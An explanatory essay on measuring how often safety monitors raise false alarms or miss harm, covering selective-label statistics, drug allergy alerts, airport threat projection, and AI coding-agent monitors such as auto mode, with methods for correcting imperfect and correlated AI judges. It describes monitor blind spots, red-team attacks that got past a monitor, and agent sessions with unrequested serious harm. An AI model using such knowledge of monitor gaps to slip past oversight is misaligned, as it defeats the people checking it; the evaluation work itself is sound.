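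Many organisations have people who decide whether to clear each hold, and some of them clear more than others. If the organisation assigns holds to reviewers at random, a lenient reviewer reveals outcomes that a strict one would have hidden. Suppose two reviewers each receive a large random share of the same holds:

| | Cleared, harmless | Cleared, harmful | Refused | Possible false alarm share |
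|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 62% | 8% | 30% | 62% to 92% |
| Reviewer B | 42% | 18% | 40% | 42% to 82% |
| Both together | | | | 62% to 82% |

Reviewer A's results show that at least 62% of the holds were false alarms, and Reviewer B's show that at least 18% were warranted. Both limits apply to all the holds because random assignment gave the two reviewers the same mix. The false alarm rate is therefore between 62% and 82%. The upper limit comes from the mistakes of Reviewer B, who is plainly worse at the job.

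Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, proved that limits of this kind are the tightest possible without further assumptions. They also showed that an exact figure can be calculated under further conditions, for example if all reviewers respond in the same way to facts missing from the log, such as a customer's tone of voice on the phone. They consider such conditions too strong for most real cases. In a simulation with ten loan officers, they found that classifiers trained on the ranges predicted repayment better than classifiers trained on the exact figure, even when the condition held. They suspect this is because the exact formula is harder to estimate from limited data.

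Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in strictness to test whether a model chooses better than a person. Their method, called contraction, starts with the cases that the most lenient person cleared and removes the ones the model considers riskiest, until the share cleared matches a stricter person's. The evaluator then compares the harm in the remaining cases with the harm in the cases the stricter person cleared, but this comparison does not give a false alarm rate.

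Kleinberg and colleagues also used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In their simulation, an algorithm could reduce the jail population by up to 42% with no increase in crime, which would mean that judges were detaining many people unnecessarily. Their algorithm was a model trained by machine learning, while the Wisconsin result concerns a fixed scoring formula, so the two results are compatible.

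### Limits when nobody can release anything

An evaluator with no releases, silent runs or reviewers to compare can still calculate an upper limit on the false alarm rate from the logs. In Manapat's example, that limit is 10.1% (100,000 / 990,000).

This limit can be lowered by making the reasonable assumption that the risk of fraud never falls as the score rises. Blocked payments are then at least as likely to be fraudulent as payments just below the threshold, whose outcomes are known. Suppose 30% of payments scoring 48 to 50 turned out to be fraudulent. Then at most 70% of the blocked payments were legitimate, so the false alarm rate is at most 7.3%. The evaluator can check the assumption below the threshold but not above it.

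*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the accuracy and fairness of algorithms when some outcomes are missing. Under the stronger assumption that the recorded facts about a case fully account for whether its outcome is missing, an evaluator can get an exact figure by estimating each case's chance of having its outcome observed and weighting by the inverse, as with a release sample. The method also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed. A monitor that blocks everything above a fixed score fails this requirement, because the blocked cases have zero chance of being observed and the evaluator cannot divide by zero.

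Liu and colleagues also show that some useful conclusions don't require assumptions about why outcomes are missing. In certain cases, they can construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for each of two groups of people, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. An operator could then justify replacing the existing algorithm without learning its error rate.

In medicine, evaluators sometimes use expert opinion when an outcome is unknown. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where doctors' expectations can affect whether anyone finds out if the patient would have recovered. It treats patients with a known outcome separately from those for whom it has only experts' guesses. This separation makes sense for monitors too, because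 a single combined rate wouldn't show how much of it depends on opinion.

### Overrides as releases that were not random

When a doctor overrides an alert, the order goes ahead and its outcome becomes visible, as with a released payment, but the doctor chose which orders to release. Suppose doctors override 600 of 1,000 alerts, and 12 of those 600 patients (2%) are injured. If the doctors heeded the alerts that worried them, the other 400 patients might have had an injury rate of 10% without the alerts. The rate for all 1,000 would then be 5.2%. Inverse-probability weighting can correct for this selection only if the log records what the doctors based their choices on, and it usually doesn't.

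The selection matters less when doctors override nearly everything. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, whatever the circumstances:

| Type of alert | Overridden |
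|---|---|
| Recorded reaction potentially life-threatening | 98.5% |
| Recorded reaction not life-threatening | 98.9% |
| Prescribed drug is the recorded allergen | 98.7% |
| Patient had received the drug before | 98.9% |
| No record of the patient receiving the drug before | 98.8% |

Prescribers accepted only 1,074 alerts, so if the hospital knew what happened after every override, the accepted alerts could change the false alarm share by only about one percentage point. But the study looked for evidence of tolerance from before the alert and did not check whether patients had reactions.

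In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. This suggests tolerance, because a patient who had reacted badly would probably not get the drug again. The software could have looked up this history before interrupting anyone, so it bears directly on whether the alert was warranted at the time. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine, which is another reason to doubt many of them.

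Having received a drug before does not prove that a patient tolerates it, however, because the earlier dose may have caused the allergy. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy. In another 18%, the record shows doses only before then, as one would expect if the patient reacted to the drug and someone recorded the reaction. The 52% is therefore better evidence of false alarms than the full 70%.

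Even the 52% is uncertain. Masud and colleagues assumed that a patient who received the drug had tolerated it, but a reaction may be delayed, mild or missing from the record. Some patients may have received the drug under a desensitisation protocol, in which staff give an allergic patient the drug in a controlled way. Others may have become sicker since their last dose, and some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in a patient who tolerated them before. The hospital's records also omit doses given elsewhere, so some patients with no earlier dose on file may have tolerated the drug too.

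The repeated doses are also less independent of one another than they appear. In 56% of all alerts, the patient received the drug yet again under a later order, which Masud and colleagues count as further evidence of tolerance. But they acknowledge that prescribers may override most alerts automatically, and a prescriber who ignores every allergy alert will give the drug again whether or not anyone checked how the patient responded last time. The 101,492 alerts also came from only 9,111 patients, so a few people with long stays and many repeat orders could account for much of the 52%.

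Masud and colleagues propose checking directly whether patients tolerated the drugs, by searching the records for antihistamine orders and using language models to look for reactions in the clinical notes. The hospital could then treat its 100,418 overrides as releases with known outcomes.

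## Testing with planted cases whose answer is known

Reviews and release samples start from real actions, so someone has to find out afterwards whether each one was harmful. An evaluator can avoid that work by inserting planted cases among the real actions. These are test actions created to be either harmless or harmful. The harmless ones measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. The harmful ones measure how often it misses harmful actions, and show whether the people who answer its prompts are paying attention. An evaluator needs both kinds, because a monitor that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the harmful cases alone.

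### Airports and hospitals

Airport screeners almost never see a weapon in baggage, which makes them more likely to miss one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this lets screeners see threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance.

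Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described an early version at the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The software had a library of nearly 2,400 images. If a screener missed one, it stopped the conveyor belt and displayed the message "You have not identified a fictional threat" and an instruction to search the bag.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large image library that represents the prohibited items, adjusting scores for things that make an item harder to spot, such as an awkward viewing angle or a cluttered bag, and pooling data until the sample is large enough. A screener who spots 16 of 20 planted weapons has a detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If the screener spotted 80 of 100, the margin would be about 8 points.

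Planting threats can also change the behaviour it measures. Screeners who regularly see fake weapons probably look harder, so their detection rate might fall if the airport stopped planting them. Planted weapons don't measure false alarms, which happen on ordinary bags. Staff can usually check whether an alarm was false by opening the bag.

In a test for American hospitals run by the Leapfrog Group, a hospital-safety organisation, prescribers enter planted orders for fictitious patients and record any warnings that appear. Seven of the test's eight categories contain dangerous orders, and the eighth contains harmless "nuisance" orders, which do not deserve an interruption. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024.

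An earlier study, *The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue* (Co, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020), compared the results of 1,599 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. Their average score on potentially fatal orders rose from 78.8% to 83.0%. Their average on nuisance orders stayed at about 89%, so the software wrongly interrupted roughly one in ten of those orders. Hospitals that alerted on nuisance orders scored about three points higher overall, which suggests that some caught more dangerous orders by warning more often.

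The 2026 study shows how misleading it can be to test with dangerous orders alone. A commercial drug database scored 94% with every possible alert switched on, while hospitals using the same database with their own settings averaged 65.7% in 2018. Judging by this score alone would favor switching every alert back on, because the score doesn't count false alarms.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

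Anthropic used planted harmful commands to compare people with auto mode, the monitor in its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ever ran.

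Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

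Testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A tester who reviewed everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline looks like alert fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Randomizing the command's position would help rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

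The experiment estimates the share of warranted interventions that people override (*a* in the earlier equation), which is missing from approval logs. Among these testers it was 86%. If real users were equally inattentive, their 97% approval rate would mean that at least 78% of prompts were unnecessary. If they were as inattentive as the testers late in a session, who approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, that minimum would fall to 40%.

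It also shows that a user's approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1% of prompts concern dangerous commands, and users approve 86% of those and 98% of the safe ones. Then about 0.9% of the approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands. An evaluator who used approvals as labels would record 86% of the dangerous commands as harmless.

Real users may behave differently, however. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The danger in the planted commands was also plain, and people would probably miss more commands whose danger is less obvious, like the agent's guess in the "cancel my job" incident.

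The 89% figure for auto mode applies to the commands Anthropic chose. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, the 1,053 sessions would have tested the monitor on little more than 20 distinct problems, although each session would still be a separate test of people.

The comparison gives no false alarm rate for auto mode, because every planted command was dangerous. The sessions also contained many routine prompts, and Anthropic could have measured false alarms by labelling those and running auto mode on them. The comparison also lacks a false alarm rate for the testers. If they rejected 3% of routine prompts, as Claude Code users do overall, then late in a session they rejected obviously dangerous commands only slightly more often, at 5%.

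### Zero false alarms in 50 actions

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents a design for AI agents in which a separate program checks every action before it runs. Fokou fed 50 legitimate actions directly to the checker, including file edits, emails, requests to approved websites and common developer commands such as installing a package. The checker blocked none of them in its default configuration and 18 (36%) in its maximum-security configuration.

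By the 3/*n* rule, zero false alarms in 50 actions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, more than three quarters of sessions with 25 harmless actions would include at least one false alarm. If the true rate were 3%, a test of 50 actions would still produce no false alarms about a fifth of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.4%, the figure Anthropic reports for auto mode, a test would need about 750 harmless actions with no false alarms. The 36% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points.

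The reasons for the 18 blocks make the zero even less convincing. Fourteen came from a classifier that Fokou had trained to recognise malicious instructions in text. It misclassified ordinary file operations, emails and web requests as attacks. The default configuration bypasses this classifier for seven types of action that it tended to flag wrongly, including all the types in those 14 blocks. If Fokou used the 50 test actions to identify those seven types, the zero is partly a result of tuning to the test.

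The other four blocks came from a language model that judged commands without seeing the agent's task. Fokou attributes them to random variation between runs, because the default configuration sends these commands through the same checks. Another run of the default configuration might therefore have blocked some of them, and four blocks would have made its false alarm rate 8%.

Sets of this size are common. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) also used 50 harmless tasks, split between four kinds of tool, to compare its own defence with others. Its defence raised no false alarms. A rival called MAGE had false alarm rates of 30% on database tasks (only three of ten) and 20% on terminal tasks (only two of ten). If the two defences were equally prone to false alarms, all five would still come from the same defence by chance about one time in sixteen.

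### Harmless actions that look risky

Most harmless actions are easy for any monitor to recognise, so a small random sample may not reveal a monitor's weaknesses. Some researchers therefore write harmless cases that resemble dangerous ones.

Beno (2026) created 2,643 synthetic actions for *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. The harmless ones include a dry run of a deletion, a file moved to the trash and a deletion command quoted inside a note. Beno tested 24 AI models as monitors, giving each a list of rules about hazards such as permanent deletion. In the main results, an action counted as interrupted if the model judged that the action matched any of 23 rules.

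The model Jev 1.14 interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%) when it had a one-sentence definition of each rule. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to the rules, the model interrupted 12 (4.8%), and the share of hazards it detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. On 60 harmless actions from new scenarios, interruptions fell from 15 to 4. Vague rules evidently caused many of the false alarms. However, Beno's labels followed the fuller rules, so a model that saw only the short definition could interpret it reasonably and still be marked wrong.

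Jev's final false positive rate was 0.83% per rule. The rate per action, which is what users experience, was nearly six times higher because each action had 23 chances to trigger a rule.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies guards that check whether data has changed between the time an agent reads it and the time it acts. It pairs each hazard with a harmless counterpart. For example, an agent may be about to publish a dataset that has passed its quality checks. The guard should stop the agent if the data then fails a check, but not if someone merely updates an audit record.

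On 1,600 harmless changes, a guard that reacted to any change blocked 100%, one that reacted to a new version number on the relevant record blocked 80%, and one that checked the actual safety conditions blocked none. These cases show what each guard responds to. But the second guard blocks whenever the version number changes, so the 80% is just the share of harmless cases in which the researchers changed it. The third guard also let through all five extra hazards that its list of conditions did not cover.

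A benchmark of risky-looking tasks may not measure a monitor's false alarms. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 1,000 tasks that sounded alarming but were fully authorised. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of them on its own and 18.2% when a monitor called GuardAgent checked its actions. The monitor cannot have caused most of the failures, since the agent failed 71% of the tasks without it. The drop of 10.5 percentage points is a better indication of the monitor's effect, but with three other models the change ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 2.3.

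### How to build a test set

The evaluator should start with a random sample of real actions, taken before the monitor decides on them. Sampling only actions that the monitor allowed would give a false alarm rate near zero, because it would leave out the ones the monitor blocked. Each case should include the information the monitor would have had, such as the user's request, since the same command can be authorised in one session and not in another.

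If privacy rules out using real actions, the evaluator can write synthetic ones and compare them with summary statistics from real use, which can reveal where the two differ. Beno's target, based on real transcripts, was for 55% of cases to be smaller than one kilobyte, but 75% of the finished cases were.

Next, the evaluator adds hard harmless cases. Good sources include past complaints and dangerous actions with one detail changed to make them safe. The evaluator should keep these cases separate from the random sample so that they can calculate a false alarm rate for each group.

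Testers should label the cases before running the monitor. Otherwise, they will be tempted to recheck only the cases where the monitor seems to have erred, which biases the result in its favour. In Beno's study, one AI model wrote and labelled the cases, and another labelled them again without seeing the first model's labels. The two agreed on 99.9% of individual labels and on every label for 96.6% of cases. Both models could still have made the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues had people check their cases as well.

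A few wrong labels can badly distort an estimate of a low rate. If 1% of the cases labeled harmless are really harmful and the monitor correctly blocks them, a true false alarm rate of 0.4% will appear to be about 1.4%.

The people who develop the monitor should not see the test set. Fokou's first results exposed gaps in the rules, which Fokou closed before measuring the published figures. That is a sensible way to improve a monitor, but it makes the test less informative about new cases. The Leapfrog Group generates a slightly different test for each hospital to prevent gaming. Beno sealed the main test set before running any models, but reused it after seeing results, and acknowledges that this makes the later comparisons exploratory.

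Anthropic worked with an outside company, Apollo Research, to find attacks that auto mode missed. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Anthropic does not report whether the changes also caused more false alarms, which it could have measured with a hidden set of harmless actions.

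### Why a rate on hard cases is not the rate on ordinary traffic

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. Among the actions that auto mode's classifier reviewed, the false alarm rate was 31.9%, about 80 times the 0.4% that Anthropic reports for real operations. Both figures can be correct, because such ambiguous actions may be rare in real use. If auto mode performed equally well on such actions in both settings, they could make up at most 1.3% of harmless real operations, since a 31.9% false alarm rate on that share would already account for the full 0.4%.

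To estimate the rate on ordinary traffic, the evaluator has to weight each group by how often it occurs. Suppose a test set contains 500 routine harmless actions and 500 hard ones:

| Group | Cases | Blocked | False alarm rate | Share of real harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 99% |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1% |

Pooling the cases gives 101 out of 1,000, or 10.1%, which describes only the mixture that the evaluator chose. Weighting each rate by its share of real harmless traffic gives 99% × 0.2% + 1% × 20%, or about 0.4%. If 3% of that traffic were hard, the result would be about 0.8%, so the evaluator also needs to measure how common hard cases are. One block in 500 routine actions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%, so most of any extra testing should be on routine actions.

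A false alarm share calculated from planted cases can mislead even more. Beno's main test set contained 768 hazardous actions and 252 harmless ones. With the fuller rules, Jev caught about 758 of the hazardous actions and interrupted 12 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its interventions were false alarms. If only 1 action in 500 were harmful, as in the opening example, the same error rates would make about 96% of interventions false alarms.

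## Estimating the rate from judges who are sometimes wrong

The judges who label interventions, whether people or AI models, make mistakes. An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the estimated false alarm rate for those errors. With several judges, the evaluator may be able to work out their error rates without any cases whose correct label is known, but only if the judges err independently, and AI judges often don't.

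### One judge with known error rates

Suppose an AI model labels 10,000 blocks and calls 34% of them false alarms. On test cases with known answers, it recognised 90% of false alarms (its sensitivity) and 80% of warranted blocks (its specificity). It therefore mistakes 20% of warranted blocks for false alarms, which inflates the 34%. The standard correction is

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

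This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. Working forwards from 20% confirms this. If 2,000 of the blocks were false alarms, the model would correctly label 1,800 of them as false alarms and mislabel 1,600 of the 8,000 warranted blocks as false alarms, for a total of 3,400.

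If the true share were 90%, the same judge would report 83%, so it would make two monitors with false alarm shares of 20% and 90% look more alike than they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw figure is too high when the true share is below a certain value and too low when it is above that value. For this judge, the value is 67%.

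The denominator measures how much better the judge is than chance. If a judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases.

Lee and colleagues also give a margin of error. Leaving out small adjustments, it is

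1.96 × √[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *s*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1),

where *o* is the observed share among *n* labelled interventions, *s* the corrected share, and *Se* and *Sp* the sensitivity and specificity, measured on *m*₁ known false alarms and *m*₀ known warranted interventions. With 100 test cases of each kind, the margin in the example is about nine points. Labelling a million more blocks would hardly reduce it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 test cases. Testing the judge on 147 warranted blocks and 53 false alarms, as a rule from Lee and colleagues suggests, would reduce it to about eight.

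But if people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen blocks and the evaluator had ignored the AI model, the margin would have been only 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on both kinds of case has to be right at least 85% of the time before it can beat human labels alone, even when the true share is 50%, where it helps most. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore most useful when the evaluator cannot label a random sample of current interventions but can test the judge on planted cases or older labelled ones.

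An evaluator who knows the judge's accuracy only roughly can calculate a range for the true share. In the example, it would be between 13% and 27% if sensitivity were between 85% and 95% and specificity between 75% and 85%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate method for judges whose error rates have known limits.

Sometimes the correction gives an impossible answer, such as a share below zero. Such a result is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity, according to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal health surveys. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI judge checked conversations with a customer transaction agent. The judge reported no defects in one batch, so the corrected number was zero or less, but people confirmed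 23 defects. If the judge had an independent 20% chance of catching each defect, as its measured sensitivity suggested, there was a more than 99% chance that it would flag at least one. But the 20% was the share of *types* of defect that the judge caught, while the correction needs the share of individual defects. The correction also needs the judge's specificity, which nobody had measured.

Even a small error rate in the judge can distort an estimate when the event being counted is rare. Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. If the model caught 90% of such harm but also reported it in 2% of sessions that had none, the corrected figures would be 4.9% and 0.5%. Auto mode would still have the lower rate, and its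 relative advantage would be much larger than the uncorrected figures suggest, but neither percentage is reliable without the grader's error rates.

### Rejected permission prompts as a test for danger

A user who answers a permission prompt is also a judge, and rejecting the prompt is a signal that the command is dangerous. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of prompts, and paid testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among theirs. If users behave like the testers, the sensitivity is 13.6%. The specificity is unknown, because nobody has published how often users reject harmless commands. Calling that rate *h*, the correction becomes

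dangerous share = (3% − *h*) / (13.6% − *h*).

| Share of harmless prompts that users reject (*h*) | Share of prompts that are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 2% | 8.6% |
| 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 0% |

The share of prompts that are dangerous could be anywhere from 0 to 22%. Most people would guess that it is near 0, since users have many reasons to reject a harmless command, such as wanting the job done another way. But an evaluator would have to know *h* very precisely to say how near. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, *h* is 2.89%, and if 0.1% are, it is 2.99%. To measure *h* to within 0.05 percentage points, an evaluator would need to plant about 450,000 harmless prompts. The published 3% is also rounded by more than 0.05 points.

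The sensitivity is uncertain too. If real users catch a smaller share of dangerous commands than the testers did, the upper limit is higher than 22%.

### Several judges and no reference

If nobody knows how accurate the judges are, their agreement with one another provides some evidence. When two judges each label every block as a false alarm or warranted, there are four possible combinations of labels. The shares of the four combinations add up to 100%, so the evaluator learns only three independent numbers. These are too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the false alarm share and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The override rate has the same problem, with one equation and three unknowns.

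A third judge raises the number of possible label combinations to eight, which gives seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Alternatively, two judges can label blocks from two populations, such as two departments, whose false alarm shares differ. Each population gives three independent numbers, so there are six numbers for six unknowns, which are the two shares and the four measures of accuracy.

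| Design | Independent numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three judges, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 | 6 |

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the problem for several judges in one population, with errors in patients' records in mind. Their method starts with provisional labels, such as those from a majority vote, and estimates each judge's accuracy against them. It then recalculates how likely each label is to be right, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

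Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solved the problem for two tests in two populations. Their method requires each test to be equally accurate in both populations, according to *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005). The populations must also have different false alarm shares, because otherwise the second provides no new information. Equal accuracy can be hard to arrange for monitors. An evaluator could get different shares by separating blocked deletions from blocked uploads, but a judge may well be better at recognising dangerous deletions than dangerous uploads.

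Both methods also assume conditional independence, meaning that among false alarms, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and the same holds among warranted interventions.

A simplified example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Three judges, A, B and C, label 1,000 blocks. Assume that each judge errs equally often on false alarms and warranted blocks. If two judges err independently at rates *a* and *b*, and disagree on a share *d* of the blocks, then

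(1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*) = 1 − 2*d*.

Suppose the evaluator observes the following:

| Pair | Disagree on | 1 − 2*d* |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 26% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 26% | 0.48 |
| B and C | 32% | 0.36 |

Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2*a*)² = 0.64, so 1 − 2*a* is 0.8 and A's error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for B and for C. If A called 82% of the blocks false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a false alarm share of (0.82 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 90%, without using any reference labels.

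The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would mean that A is wrong 90% of the time and that the false alarm share is 10%. The labels fit both answers equally well, so the evaluator has to assume that most judges are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid-Skene model to AI judges, chooses between the two answers by agreement with the majority vote.

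Treating the best judge as infallible is simpler, but it biases the estimated error rates of the other judges. Walter and Irwig make this point about senior doctors, whom people are tempted to treat this way. In the example, treating A's labels as the truth would make B's error rate look like 26% instead of 20%.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Now suppose B and C are two models from the same family. Each still errs on 20% of blocks, but they often err on the same ones, so they disagree on only 12% of blocks instead of 32%. The calculation now puts A's error rate at 22% and the error rates of B and C at 6%. It counts the errors B and C share as evidence of their accuracy, so A appears to be the worst judge when it is actually the best.

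The full Dawid-Skene model, which allows each judge different error rates on the two kinds of block, does no better. Given these labels, it would estimate a false alarm share of about 78%, although the true share is 90%. It would also estimate that A recognises only 40% of warranted blocks, when A recognises 90%. More blocks would only make the estimates settle more firmly on the wrong values. With three judges, the model also fits the data perfectly, so the evaluator could not detect the error from the labels.

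Recent studies have found shared errors of about this size in AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (it is 0.63 for B and C in the example). A common way to express the loss is the effective number of judges,

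*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. For the three models it is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Ten weaker judges (five openly available models, each with two kinds of prompt) were worth about 3.5. This number describes how much the judges' errors average out, and doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between top models from different companies, and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between top models and weaker ones was only 0.07. Adding five weaker models to six top ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a panel of the three top models from different companies was slightly more accurate than the larger panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

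Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method labelled 70.7% of these sentences correctly, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote (72.0%), but it did slightly better than the vote on another set. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found about the same effective number of judges on a set of questions with definite answers.

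Many models show this tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after adjusting for the company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge, including Jev, which Beno tested as a monitor. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

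The judge may also share errors with the monitor. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because the judges accept wrong answers they would have given too. A judge that misreads a harmless command the same way the monitor did will call the block warranted, so the estimated false alarm share will be too low.

Some methods try to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this for AI judges. But each link between judges adds an unknown, and three judges supply only enough independent numbers to estimate the unknowns already there. Four judges supply 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves room for at most six more.

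Measuring shared errors on cases with known answers is usually better, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's planted commands make this possible for one pair of judges, the human testers and auto mode. Both missed the same 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed about 100, so they shared somewhat more errors than chance predicts, at least on those commands.

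### A model labels everything and people check a sample

Prediction-powered inference does not assume independence. An AI model labels every intervention, people label a small random sample of them, and the evaluator uses the sample to estimate how far off the model's total is.

Suppose a model calls 30% of 10,000 blocks false alarms. People check 200 blocks chosen at random and call 38% of them false alarms, while the model calls 31% of the same 200 false alarms. The model's figure is therefore about seven points too low, and the corrected estimate is

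30% + (38% − 31%) = 37%.

The precision depends on how often the model's labels differ from people's. Suppose they differ on 22 of the 200 blocks, with 18 labeled false alarms only by people and 4 only by the model. The margin of error is then about 4.6 points, compared with 6.7 for people's labels alone. People would have to check about 430 blocks to match that without the model. If the labels differed on 60 of the 200 blocks, however, the margin would be 7.6 points, which is worse than not using the model.

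A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by deciding how much weight to give the model. The formula becomes

people's share in the sample + *λ* × (model's share overall − model's share in the sample),

where *λ* is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. When *λ* is 0, the evaluator ignores the model, and when it is 1, the result is the simple version above. In the example, the best value is about 0.8, which gives 37.2%.

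Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An operator who uses the same model as both monitor and judge should not expect to save more than that.

Prediction-powered inference treats people's labels as correct, so any mistakes reviewers make carry over into its estimate. The labeled cases must also be a random sample rather than, say, only appeals. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume that the choice of cases to label doesn't depend on earlier answers. An evaluator who keeps sending reviewers the kinds of cases the model has just handled badly needs a version designed for adaptive sampling.

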